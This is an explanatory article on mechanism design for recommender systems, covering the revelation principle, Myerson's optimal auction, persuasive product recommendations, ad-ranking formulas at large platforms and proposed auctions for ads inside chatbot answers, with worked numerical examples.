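# Mechanism design for recommender systems: why money and social choice functions are hard to apply to content ranking

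## Recommender systems and the basics of mechanism design

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each of its users, such as the products on a shop's front page, the posts in a social feed, or the next video or song. Mechanism design is a branch of economic theory that studies how to make good collective decisions when the people affected hold private information and act in their own interest. Economists first applied it to auctions, regulation and the funding of public goods. Computer scientists have since applied it to recommender systems, where a platform divides its users' attention among producers who know more about their own abilities and costs than the platform does.

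In an auction, a bid measures in dollars how much the bidder values the item, and the seller usually wants to maximize revenue. Most people who scroll through a feed pay nothing for individual items, so the platform can't use prices to measure how much they value each one. It also has no agreed rule for deciding when a gain to some users justifies a loss to other users or to the people who make the content.

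Mechanism design dates from 1960, when the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In 1972 he added the question of whether participants would have an incentive to send truthful messages. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the theory became widely useful with this second step. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote the survey as background to the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

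### How a feed is built

A large platform has millions or billions of items it could show. No system can examine all of them closely each time someone opens the app, so a fast first stage, called candidate selection, cuts the pool to perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand. This stage may gather recent posts from accounts the user follows, items popular nearby, and items similar to ones the user has chosen before. To find similar items, many systems represent each user and each item as a point (an embedding) in the same abstract space, with users placed close to the items they tend to choose.

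Slower and more accurate models then predict how likely the user is to click, like, share or hide each candidate, and how long they would watch it. A formula weights these predictions and combines them into one score. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a share 5 and a hide −20. A post with predicted chances of 10% for a like, 1% for a share and 0.1% for a hide scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. Another post, with chances of 6%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.06 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.17 and ranks higher. If the platform cuts the weight on shares to 1, the scores become 0.09 and 0.05 and the order reverses, although the predictions are the same. People at the company choose the weights based on their judgment of which responses matter.

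The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole. It may break up a run of posts by one author, mix topics, or leave slots for advertisements. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that one recommender commonly picks the content and a separate one, with a different objective, picks the ads.

### Why one user's ranking affects another's

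Users want items worth their time, including items they would not have known to search for. Producers want an audience, an income or both, and advertisers want buyers. The platform's interest depends on its business. A subscription service needs people to renew and a shop earns from sales, but Stray and colleagues observe that some news publishers do not expect their recommender to make money. They also consider non-users, since what people read and buy affects others who never open the app.

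A recommender system computes each user's list more or less independently of other users' lists. This would do no harm if the pool of items never changed. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary recommender that knows every user's tastes perfectly. If the set of creators is fixed, its best policy is to give each user the item with the highest *affinity*, the paper's measure of how well a user and an item match, and no user's recommendation affects any other's. If the platform could also dictate what each creator makes, it would have to plan for all users jointly, much like deciding where to put a limited number of warehouses to serve a whole population. On real platforms, creators decide for themselves what to make and whether to continue, and the audience the ranking sends them influences that decision.

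An example adapted from earlier work by Mladenov and others has two creators and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to creator 1 and three to creator 2. A creator who draws fewer than four viewers in a period leaves. An ordinary recommender sends every user to the closer creator, so creator 2 gets three viewers and leaves, after which all eight users see creator 1. A recommender that accounted for later periods would send creator 2 one of the five users who is nearly indifferent between the two creators. Both creators would then have four viewers and stay.

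To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose every user gets 10 units of utility from the closer creator, creator 2's three followers get only 4 from creator 1, and the borderline user gets 9 from creator 2. The ordinary recommender produces a total of 80 in the first period and 50 + 12 = 62 in every later one. The far-sighted recommender produces 40 + 9 + 30 = 79 in every period. The second policy produces much more total user utility over time, but the borderline user loses 1 in every period, and creator 1 gets four viewers instead of the five it would have had in the first period and the eight in every later one. Boutilier and colleagues accept that whether the second policy is best depends on the objective.

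### The basic definitions in one ranking case

So far we have assumed that the platform knows how many viewers creator 2 needs. Suppose instead that she needs either three or four, and only she knows which. Her minimum is her *type*, the private information that a participant holds. An *outcome* here is an assignment of users to creators. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a participant of a given type. Creator 2's utility is her number of viewers if she reaches her minimum. Otherwise she leaves, and her utility is 0.

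A *social choice function* specifies which outcome should follow from each possible set of types. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) describes it as a summary of a society's goals that maps facts such as individual preferences to final outcomes. One way to define such a function is to score every outcome with a formula, called a *social welfare function*, and choose the outcome with the highest score. If the formula sums the users' utilities, the platform should send creator 2 three viewers when three are enough (total 80) and four when she needs four (total 79).

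A *mechanism* is the rule the platform runs to turn what participants report or do into an outcome. One mechanism asks creator 2 for her minimum and sends her that many viewers. It fails *incentive compatibility*, the property that no participant gains by misreporting their type, because a creator who needs only three viewers gets three if she answers honestly and four if she claims to need four. Always sending her three viewers gives her no reason to lie, but she would leave if she needed four. That rule therefore fails *individual rationality*, the property that everyone does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

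An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. When the platform simply asks, creator 2's equilibrium strategy is to answer "four" regardless of the truth, so the platform learns nothing. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it is best no matter what the others do. Bayesian equilibrium is a weaker standard, which requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others.

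If the platform can only choose between three viewers and four, no rule can both respond to creators' reports and keep those reports honest. Let *a* be the chance of a fourth viewer after the report "four", and *b* the chance after the report "three". A creator who needs only three viewers reports honestly only if *b* is at least *a*, and one who needs four only if *a* is at least *b*. Both conditions hold only when *a* = *b*, and then the report doesn't affect the chance of a fourth viewer.

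### Myerson's framework: beliefs, reports and recommendations

In papers published between 1979 and 1986, Myerson gave such problems a general form, building on John Harsanyi's model of games in which each player knows their own type and assigns probabilities to everyone else's. In the ranking case, let *p* be the probability the platform assigns to creator 2 needing four viewers. Always sending three gives users 80 if she stays and 62 if she leaves, or 80 − 18*p* on average. Always sending four gives 79. The platform should therefore always send four if *p* exceeds 1/18, a little under 6%.

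In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson defines a mechanism design problem by the public actions a designer can enforce, the private actions open to each participant, and the participants' possible types, beliefs and utilities. For a feed, the ranking is the enforceable action, and what users watch and what creators make are private actions.

A designer could choose among endless mechanisms, such as menus, contests, sealed bids and rounds of bargaining. The *revelation principle* makes the search manageable. It states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a *direct* mechanism in which participants simply report their types and honesty is an equilibrium. Several economists found it independently in the late 1970s. Myerson's version appeared in a 1977 working paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, which a journal published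 in 1979.

The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which a participant of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). We then build a new mechanism that takes a reported type *r* and does whatever the old one would have done on receiving *m*(*r*). Reporting *r* therefore gets a participant exactly what sending *m*(*r*) would have got her before. Sending *m*(*t*) was optimal for a participant of type *t* in the original equilibrium, so reporting *t* is optimal for her in the new mechanism.

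Suppose a creator has three viewers, each worth $1 to her, and the platform sells a "boost" that adds a fourth for $2. If she needs at least four viewers to stay on the platform, she buys the boost, because $4 − $2 = $2 is better than leaving with nothing. If three are enough, she doesn't buy it, because $3 is better than $2. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the platform asks for the minimum number of viewers she needs and, if she reports four, sends the extra viewer and charges her $2. She has no reason to lie, because the platform only does what she would have done herself.

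The principle is most useful for proving that something cannot work. Without payments, no honest direct mechanism can separate the two types of creator by sending them three or four viewers, so no contest or negotiation limited to those outcomes can either. The principle does not describe what a real institution should look like, so researchers find the best direct mechanism and then translate it into something practical. It also does not rule out bad equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a mechanism may have several equilibria, and participants may settle on a bad one even though a good one exists. Maskin's work on implementation addressed that problem.

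Myerson extended the principle from information to actions. His Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes a trustworthy mediator who takes a confidential report from each participant and then privately recommends an action to each. Participants can lie to the mediator, a problem that economists call adverse selection, or ignore the recommendation, which they call moral hazard. A plan is incentive compatible in this wider sense if honesty and *obedience* together form an equilibrium, so that nobody gains by lying, disobeying, or doing both. The proof carries over because the mediator can work out the lies that people would have told under the original mechanism and the actions they would then have taken, and recommend those actions.

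Obedience matters in the ranking case because the platform cannot force the borderline user to watch creator 2. She gets 9 from the recommendation but would get 10 from creator 1. If the time and effort of finding creator 1 herself would lower her payoff by *c*, she follows the recommendation only if 9 is at least 10 − *c*. The far-sighted plan therefore works only if *c* is at least 1, or if she does not know that creator 1 would give her more.

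What participants do not know can indeed help a mediator. Myerson illustrates this with a game based on one by Robert Aumann, in which two players each choose *x* or *y*:

| | Player 2 chooses *x* | Player 2 chooses *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses *x* | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Player 1 chooses *y* | 4 and 4 | 1 and 5 |

The players would like 4 each, but player 1 would then switch to *x* and take 5. They could toss a coin between the two stable pairs, (5, 1) and (1, 5), for an average of 3 each. A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes with nonzero payoffs, with equal probability, and telling each player only their own part. When player 1 hears "*y*", player 2 is equally likely to have heard "*x*" or "*y*". Obeying gives player 1 an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and disobeying gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so player 1 has no reason to disobey. Each player averages about 3.33,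 the highest equal payoff that any such scheme can give. The scheme would fail if the mediator announced both instructions to both players. A personalised feed is private in the same way, because each user sees only their own list.

### What payments add

Charging $2 for the boost separated the two types of creator, which questions alone could not do. The fourth viewer is worth $4 to a creator who would otherwise leave and $1 to one who would stay anyway, so at any price between $1 and $4, only the creator who would otherwise leave buys the boost.

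Most of mechanism design assumes *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that a participant's utility equals the value of the outcome to them minus what they pay, or *v* − *p*. A payment then never changes how much someone values an outcome, and a dollar counts the same for everyone. Payments between participants cancel out of total utility, so the designer can pick the outcome with the highest total value and use money only to give participants a reason to report their values truthfully.

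Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s that payments can make honest reporting each person's best choice. In the simplest version of their mechanism, each person reports what a project is worth to them, the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than its cost, and each person then pays the cost minus the total that everyone else reported. To apply this to the borderline user, suppose that utilities are in dollars and the platform knows that creator 2 needs four viewers, but not how much her three followers would mind losing her. Each follower would in fact lose 10 − 4 = $6, while keeping the creator would cost the borderline user $1. Honest reports add up to $18, so the change goes ahead, and each follower pays 1 − 12 = −$11, so she receives $11. Her payoff is 6 + 11 = $17, which equals the net gain to everyone, 18 − 1. Since each follower's payoff equals the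 total, she wants the decision that makes the total largest, and an honest report secures it whatever the others report.

The platform has paid out $33 for a change worth $17. It can reduce this cost by charging each follower an amount that depends only on the other followers' reports, so she cannot change it by lying. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the payments generally do not add up to the cost, and that returning any surplus to the participants removes their incentive to be honest. Without quasi-linear utility, in a broad range of settings, dictatorship is the only rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy.

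Private information can also prevent worthwhile trades when payments are allowed. Myerson gives an example in which an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. Trade can benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. If a mediator always sets the price halfway between the reported values, a seller with value $0 expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30 from honesty and 0.5 × 90 = $45 from claiming $80. Among plans that treat the two sides alike, the best one that keeps both honest and willing to take part sets a price of $50 when the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100. If the reports are $0 and $20, they trade at $20 with probability 5/6, and if the reports are $80 and $100, they trade at $80 with the same probability. A seller with value $0 then expects $33.33 whether they tell the truth or claim $80, but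 there is a 1/12 chance that a worthwhile trade does not happen. The plan also depends on confidentiality. A seller with value $0 who learned that the buyer had reported $100 could claim $80 and expect $66.67, compared with $50 for telling the truth.

### The proposal to treat a recommender as a mechanism

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, all at Google Research, drew these pieces together in their 2023 paper and in a shorter version for the AAAI conference, *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024). They object to the habit of optimising each user's recommendations separately, and they propose mechanism design as the framework for a system that takes account of everyone it affects. The basic translation is straightforward:

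| Part of the theory | Part of a recommender system | In the two-creator case |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Users and creators; also sellers, advertisers, regulators, rival platforms | Eight users and two creators |
| Types | Tastes, skills, costs, beliefs | Creator 2's minimum audience |
| The mechanism's action | The joint set of recommendations to all users, or a policy for making them over time | Which users go to which creator |
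| Participants' strategies | What users watch or buy; what creators make | Creator 2's report, and her choice to stay or leave |
| Outcome | What each user consumes and how much engagement each creator receives | Who watches whom, and who remains |
| Utility | Each participant's preferences over their part of the outcome | Affinity for users, audience for creators |
| Social choice function | The platform's objective | The highest total user utility |

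The parts of a mechanism design model are harder to specify for a realistic recommender system. A user's outcome is a stream of items over weeks or years, and its value is not the sum of the items' separate values. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a music service which added up affinities would play each listener's favourite song forever. The platform never observes some outcomes, such as whether a camera suited its buyer. Users cannot fully report their preferences over so many items, so the platform has to infer their types from behaviour and occasional questions. Even with perfect information, the computation is difficult because the joint action covers every user at once.

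They also depart from the usual assumption that all participants are equally strategic. They expect creators, who compete for an audience, to plan around the ranking and one another. Users may try to steer their own future recommendations, but are unlikely to reason about the strategies of creators or other users. If that is right, honest reporting is mainly a problem with creators.

The platform also has to share information with creators. A creator whose video finds no audience cannot tell whether nobody wants the subject, the video is poor, or many others have made something similar, and each explanation calls for a different response. The platform often can tell, and Boutilier and colleagues suggest that it point creators to underserved audiences, with safeguards for private data. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) analyses a difficulty that arises when the designer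 has private knowledge, which is that its choice of mechanism can reveal what it knows. To conceal that knowledge, the designer must choose a mechanism that does not depend on it, even though the knowledge affects which mechanism it would prefer. For example, if a platform suddenly offers bonuses for cooking videos, creators can infer something about demand.

Both papers are research agendas, and their evidence is the stylised example of two creators, which assumes perfect information and creators who follow a fixed rule. The example shows that separate optimisation can hurt users, but not how often this happens on a real platform or how much a better policy would recover. The authors see value in writing down a social choice function even where a platform cannot fully achieve it, because designers then have to state how they trade one group's interests against another's. They also make clear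 that the framework cannot determine which trade is right. The mapping has no separate entry for payments, although payments made creator 2's honest report possible.

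## Auctions for product recommendations and advertisements

Mechanism design is easiest to apply to a recommender system when producers pay to appear in it, for example when sellers bid for a sponsored slot at the top of a shop's search results. The money can also be artificial. *Recommender Systems* (Wei, Moreau and Jennings, 2003) describes a market in which several recommendation methods bid for space in a browser's sidebar and earned a reward when the user picked their suggestion. An earlier version of the market had let methods that won early outbid better ones.

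### The revenue-maximizing auction

Suppose a platform has one slot to sell and several sellers want it. Each seller knows its own value *v*, the profit it would make from the slot. The platform knows only how likely each value is, and one seller's value carries no information about another's. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) found the auction with the highest average revenue under these conditions. The revelation principle allowed him to search only among direct mechanisms in which sellers report their values honestly.

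Let *x*(*v*) be the chance that a seller reporting *v* wins, averaged over what the others might report, and *p*(*v*) its average payment. An honest seller expects a profit of *U*(*v*) = *v* · *x*(*v*) − *p*(*v*). If it reports a lower value *s* instead, it gets the profit of a seller worth *s*, plus an extra *v* − *s* each time it wins. Honesty is therefore best only if *U*(*v*) is at least *U*(*s*) + (*v* − *s*) · *x*(*s*). A seller worth *s* must not gain by claiming *v* either, and the two conditions together give

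(*v* − *s*) · *x*(*s*) ≤ *U*(*v*) − *U*(*s*) ≤ (*v* − *s*) · *x*(*v*).

So a seller with a higher value must win at least as often as one with a lower value. Letting *s* approach *v* also shows that profit rises with value at the rate *x*(*v*). A seller's profit therefore equals the profit of a seller with the lowest possible value, plus the integral of *x* from that lowest value up to the seller's own. The platform can set the lowest-value seller's profit to zero, and the winning probabilities then determine the profit of every other seller.

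To find the average revenue, let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a seller's value is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) the density of values at *v*. When the platform raises the winning chance of a seller worth *v*, it can charge that seller up to *v* more per extra win. But every seller with a higher value could pretend to be worth *v*, so the platform must leave each of them more profit too. Those sellers have total probability 1 − *F*(*v*). The net gain, per unit of probability at *v*, is

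*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*).

This quantity is the *virtual value*. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) reverses the order of integration to prove that expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value.

The best rule is therefore to give the slot to the seller with the highest virtual value, and to leave it unsold if every virtual value is below what the slot is worth to the platform. The winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won. This works as long as virtual values rise with actual values, a condition called regularity. When they do not, Myerson holds the virtual value constant across each problematic range of actual values, so that sellers within the same range tie.

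His derivation implies that average revenue depends only on who wins in each situation and on the profit left to a seller with the lowest possible value, not on the auction's format. If two auctions both place the seller with the highest value and leave a seller with the lowest possible value no profit, they raise the same amount on average, even if one charges winners their own bids and the other charges the second-highest bid. Once that profit is zero, a platform can raise more only by changing what it recommends.

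### What the platform gains and what it gives up

If two sellers' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1, then *F*(*v*) = *v* and *f*(*v*) = 1. The virtual value is therefore *v* − (1 − *v*) = 2*v* − 1, which is negative when *v* is below 50 cents. If an empty slot is worth nothing to the platform, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 50 cents.

Without a reserve, the winner pays the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3 of a dollar. With the 50-cent reserve, both sellers' values exceed the reserve a quarter of the time, and the winner then pays 2/3 of a dollar on average. Half the time only one seller's value exceeds it, and that seller pays 1/2 of a dollar. The platform sells nothing in the remaining quarter of cases. Average revenue is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12 of a dollar.

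| Average per slot | No reserve | Reserve of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's revenue | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Sellers' profit | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2/3 | 7/12 |

The reserve earns the platform an extra 1/12 but costs the sellers 1/6. The total falls because the slot sometimes stays empty even though a seller wants it. If the platform could instead fill the slot with an unpaid recommendation that brings it 20 cents in future business, it should sell the slot only when 2*v* − 1 is at least 0.20, which raises the reserve to 60 cents.

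A different loss appears when the platform expects sellers' values to fall in different ranges. Suppose seller A's value still lies between $0 and $1, while seller B's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2. B's virtual value is *v* − (1 − *v*/2)/(1/2) = 2*v* − 2. If A's value is $0.80 and B's is $1.20, A's virtual value is 0.60 and B's is 0.40, so A gets the slot even though B values it more. A pays $0.70, the value at which its virtual value would equal B's.

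A second-price auction would have sold the slot to B for $0.80, which earns the platform more in this instance and gives the slot to the seller who values it most. The handicap raises revenue on other occasions. When A's value is above 50 cents, B must beat it by 50 cents and pay that much more, so if A's value is 80 cents, a B who values the slot at $1.90 pays $1.30 instead of 80 cents. On average, the optimal auction earns 31/48, or about 65 cents, compared with 42 cents for a second-price auction with no reserve. Myerson describes this as discrimination against bidders whose values could be higher, which discourages them from understating values near the top of their range.

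If the platform's beliefs about bidders' values are wrong, it earns less revenue, but bidders still gain nothing by lying, since the winner pays the lowest report that would have won. The assumption that bidders' values are independent matters more. Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value the object at 10 or 100, and whose values match two times out of three. The seller can then collect the object's full value, 70 on average, by attaching a side bet to every low report. A bidder who reports 10 pays 30 if the other reports 100 and gains 15 on average if the other reports 10. A bidder who truly values the object at 10 breaks even on this bet, while one who values it at 100 but reports 10 expects to lose 15. Sellers of similar products probably have related values, but a shop that charged the losers of its auctions would struggle to attract bidders.

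### Recommendations that customers can ignore

Myerson's auction allocates an object directly, but a platform that sells a sponsored slot can't guarantee a sale, because the customer decides whether to buy. *Optimal Recommender System Design* (Lee, 2021) adds this decision to the auction. The platform knows how well each product matches the customer, each seller knows its own profit margin, and the customer knows neither. The platform announces a rule for choosing recommendations and charging sellers, and the rule must make it worthwhile for the customer to follow the recommendations.

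His example is a customer looking for bug spray, choosing between a chemical and a natural product. Each has less than a 50% chance of being a good match. The customer gains as much from a good match as they lose from a bad one, so without advice they buy nothing. Sellers' margins are uniformly distributed between $0 and $1. A second-price auction with a 50-cent reserve would maximize revenue if the customer always followed the recommendation. But the winner is the seller with the higher margin, so the customer learns nothing about the match. The customer therefore ignores the recommendation, and sellers have no reason to pay for it.

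Lee's solution gives the winner a discount if its product is a good match and a surcharge if it is a bad one. Suppose each product has a 40% chance of being a good match, worth $1 to the customer, and otherwise costs the customer $1. A discount and surcharge of about 8 cents are then just enough to make a recommended product a good match half the time. If the natural spray is a good match with a margin of 60 cents, and the chemical one is a bad match with a margin of 70 cents, their effective bids are 60 + 8 = 68 cents and 70 − 8 = 62 cents. The natural spray, which would have lost the ordinary auction, wins and pays 62 − 8 = 54 cents.

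A larger discount would make the recommendation more informative but reduce the platform's revenue, so the platform sets the discount at 8 cents. At that discount, the customer is indifferent between buying the recommended spray and buying nothing. Credibility keeps the customer from being worse off for following the advice, but in this example the customer gains nothing on average from the recommender, and the platform and the sellers get all the benefit of better matching.

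The general rule ranks each seller by its virtual value minus a "cost of persuasion". When the customer's alternative to buying is attractive, this cost is a constant times the gap in value between that alternative and the product. The constant measures how much revenue the platform loses by keeping its advice persuasive. It is zero when the customer starts out close enough to indifferent that they would follow the revenue-maximizing recommendation anyway. If even the best possible product is worse than the alternative, no recommendation can persuade the customer to buy.

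Lee uses the model to examine whether platforms should be allowed to use private data about sellers. If margins are uniform between $0 and $1, a seller's virtual value rises twice as fast as its margin, so an extra 10 cents of margin adds 20 cents of virtual value. If the platform can observe the margin, the same 10 cents adds 10 cents to what it can charge. The match between customer and product then counts for more in the ranking, and customers benefit. This holds for many common distributions, provided that the platform would always rather recommend some product than none. Sellers lose all their profit if the platform knows their margins exactly. Lee also compares the revenue-maximizing system with one that maximizes everybody's combined surplus. If customers would always buy something, maximizing combined surplus makes them better off and lowers the joint profit of platform and sellers.

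These results assume that the customer knows the platform's rule and that the platform follows it. A real customer sees a sponsored label and can't tell whether the discount for a good match was 8 cents or nothing. Lee also takes product prices as given, so sellers in the model cannot pass the cost of winning on to customers.

### Bidders with opinions about thousands of items

So far, each bidder's private information has been a single number. A buyer choosing among all the restaurants in a city has a value for each one, and Myerson's solution does not extend to this case. Even with one buyer, the description of a nearly optimal way to sell many items may grow exponentially with the number of items. In *Recommender Systems meet Mechanism Design*, Cai and Daskalakis (2021) use a standard tool from recommender systems to reduce the problem. Their bidders are buyers who pay for the items they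 receive, and the seller wants revenue.

Matrix factorization assumes that each person's values for *N* items are approximately a weighted mix of *k* "archetypes", where *k* is much smaller than *N*. If the items are restaurants, one archetype might have high values for cheap noodle bars and another for quiet places with tablecloths. A buyer's type is then *k* weights instead of *N* values, and a designer can look for a good mechanism that takes only the weights as input.

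Two obstacles remain. Buyers have never heard of the archetypes, so they can't report their weights, and their true values only roughly fit the model. To address the first, Cai and Daskalakis ask the buyer whether they would pay a given price for a given item. Each answer halves the range of possible values for that item, and a least-squares calculation then recovers the weights. In the simplest case, each archetype has an item that only it values, so *k* items are enough. With 20 archetypes and values up to $100, finding each value to within a dollar takes about 7 questions, or 140 in all, however many restaurants the city has. If the archetypes are random and less well behaved, the number of questions can grow with the square of *k*, but it still does not depend on *N*.

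For the second obstacle, they prove that a mechanism designed for the simplified model can be adapted to real buyers with limited loss. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the model's values are within ε of a buyer's true values on every item. Then all buyers still do at least as well by taking part as by staying out, and all but a fraction ε of types can gain only a small amount by lying. Revenue falls short of the simplified mechanism's by at most the number of buyers times an amount of the same order as that gain. Neither bound depends on the number of items.

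The bounds depend on the number of buyers, *m*. For small errors, the largest term in the possible gain from lying is proportional to the square root of *m*ε, so making the model a hundred times more accurate shrinks that term only tenfold. With a million buyers competing in one mechanism, the guarantee means little unless ε is far below one in a million. Cai and Daskalakis also start from an existing mechanism for the *k* weights and measure the loss in revenue relative to that mechanism, not to the best possible one. Their questions work because "would you pay $12 for this?" has a definite meaning to a restaurant customer, whereas the same question about the next post in a free feed would be hypothetical.

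### How advertising platforms combine money and quality

Large advertising platforms don't rank ads by bid alone. Advertisers commonly bid for a click, an installation or a sale, and the platform must predict how often each ad will produce one. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes an app store that multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of an installation and gives the slot to the app with the highest score. The winner pays only if the user installs the app, and the price is the lowest bid that would still have won, given the next app's score and the reserve price.

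Many platforms also add a term for the user's experience. The following invented example shows what that term does:

| Per 1,000 showings | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $2 | $1 |
| Predicted clicks | 10 | 30 |
| Bid × clicks | $20 | $30 |
| Adjustment for user experience | $0 | −$15 |
| Score | $20 | $15 |

Without the adjustment, B wins, pays 67 cents a click and brings in $20. With it, A wins, pays $1.50 a click and brings in $15. To spare users an ad they dislike, the platform gives up $5 in revenue, and advertisers as a group get a placement worth $20 instead of one worth $30. If the penalty reflects five extra hides per thousand showings, the platform has priced each hide at $3 without any user reporting that value.

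The two largest advertising companies describe scores of this kind in their public documents. Instagram, which Meta owns, computes a "total value score" from the bid, the estimated chance that the user takes the action the advertiser wants, and an ad quality score. The quality score depends on whether people view or hide the ad and on features such as sensational language. The highest bidder therefore doesn't always win. Meta's *Bidding overview*, written for developers, explains that the system combines a bid and the probability of the desired result into an "effective bid".

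Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors that determine an ad's score, including the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, and the context of the search. Google also sets minimum scores, which work like reserve prices. In its example, seven ads score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. If an ad needs 0 to appear at all and 40 to appear above the search results, two ads appear above the results, two appear lower down and three do not run. Advertisers with better ads can often pay less per click. Sellers in Lee's model get a similar discount for a good match. Lee derives the size of the discount from what it takes to persuade the customer, whereas Google and Meta choose their own weights and do not state them in these documents.

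*UGR* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of Taobao's shopping app by its owner Alibaba, gives an explicit formula for ranking ordinary products and ads together. Each item's score is *z* + α · *q* · *b*, where *z* is a recommendation score learned from user behaviour, *q* is the predicted click rate, *b* is the bid, and the constant α sets the exchange rate between advertisers' money and the platform's estimate of what users want. Ordinary products have no bid, so they are ranked on *z* alone. Suppose α is 2 and an ad with a click rate of 5% and a *z* of 1.7 competes with an ordinary product that scores 2.0. The ad must bid more than 3 yuan per click to rank higher. An ad with the same click rate that suits the user better, with a *z* of 1.9, must bid more than 1 yuan. If Alibaba cut α to 1, the first ad would have to bid more than 6 yuan.

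Past advertising can bias that estimate. The model trains on records of what Taobao displayed, including items that appeared because an advertiser had paid. It would therefore give heavily advertised products a higher *z*, and the formula would then count their bids a second time. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues train a separate component to absorb the effect of past advertising and remove it before the system goes live. In tests on Taobao, their model raised the number of transactions by 3.29% and the value of goods sold by 2.10%. Both versions used the same auction rules, so these gains reflect the new ranking model and don't show whether α is set well for users.

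Real ad auctions also depart from the theory in how they charge. Google, Taobao and others have used the generalized second-price auction, in which each winner pays the minimum needed to keep its position. Honest bidding is optimal in this auction when there is one slot, but not when there are several. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks and the next one 80, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $1. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser gets the top slot, pays $8 a click and earns 100 × ($10 − $8) = $200. If it bids $7 instead, it gets the second slot, pays $1 a click and earns 80 × ($10 − $1) = $720.

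Many advertisers no longer choose a bid for each click. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) studies advertisers who give an automated system a target, such as $10 per sale, and let it bid using the platform's predictions. An advertiser who has bought ten sales at $6 each could pay up to $50 for the eleventh and still average $10, whereas a bidder with quasi-linear utility and a value of $10 per sale would never pay more than $10. The amount an automated bidder will pay for one sale depends on what it paid for the others, so even in advertising a bid can misstate what a single placement is worth to the advertiser. Because the bids rely on the platform's predictions, an error in those predictions changes both the ranking and what advertisers appear to want.

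### Auctions inside chatbot answers

Chatbots have recently begun to sell recommendations too. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of conversation, run an auction and place sponsored items. Its bidding has quickly become more automated. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported in August that advertisers could aim for clicks likely to lead to a purchase while still paying per click. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* that OpenAI began replacing two manual bid caps with average-cost targets in November.

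Prices for ChatGPT ads are not yet a good measure of their value. In September, Osmundson (2026) found in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like* that advertisers paid between $3 and $22 a click, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap. By November, Rijo (2026) had calculated in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a click would be worth about 26 cents to an advertiser who wanted the same rate of return as on Google, while one known account was paying $1.72.

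Most companies put the ad in a separate slot attached to the answer, so the auctions described above need few changes. Researchers are also working on ads that form part of the answer itself, which makes it harder to define what the advertiser is buying. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes a separate auction for each segment of an answer, such as a sentence or paragraph. The auctions maximize revenue subject to Myerson's two constraints, honest bidding and willing participation, and are designed to keep the answer close to what the chatbot would have written without ads. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) instead proposes selling adjustments to the activity of particular neurons in the model, with a limit on how much they may worsen the answer.

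*LLM-Auction* (2025) removes the separate auction stage. The language model receives the user's question, the candidate ads and the bids, and is trained to write answers that score well on a combination of advertiser value and user experience. In simulations the method allocated ads more efficiently than earlier ones, but another language model judged the answers in place of real users. The method satisfies the usual incentive properties only approximately. Myerson's payment rule requires that a higher bid never reduce an advertiser's chance of winning. This is much harder to guarantee when a trained model writes the text than when a formula ranks the ads, where it is easy.

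Placing an ad within an answer also makes Lee's obedience problem worse. A shopper who sees a separate sponsored slot can give it less weight and trust the rest of the page. If payment may have influenced any sentence, a cautious shopper has to give less weight to the whole answer, including the parts no advertiser paid for.

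## Recommending untested items when users can ignore the advice

Lee's platform used payments from sellers to make its recommendations worth following. Many recommenders face the same obedience problem without payments. Someone has to try a new restaurant, film or route before the platform can tell others whether it is good, but each user would rather choose whatever already looks best. The platform can't order anyone to experiment, so it has to persuade users by choosing what to tell them and what to withhold.

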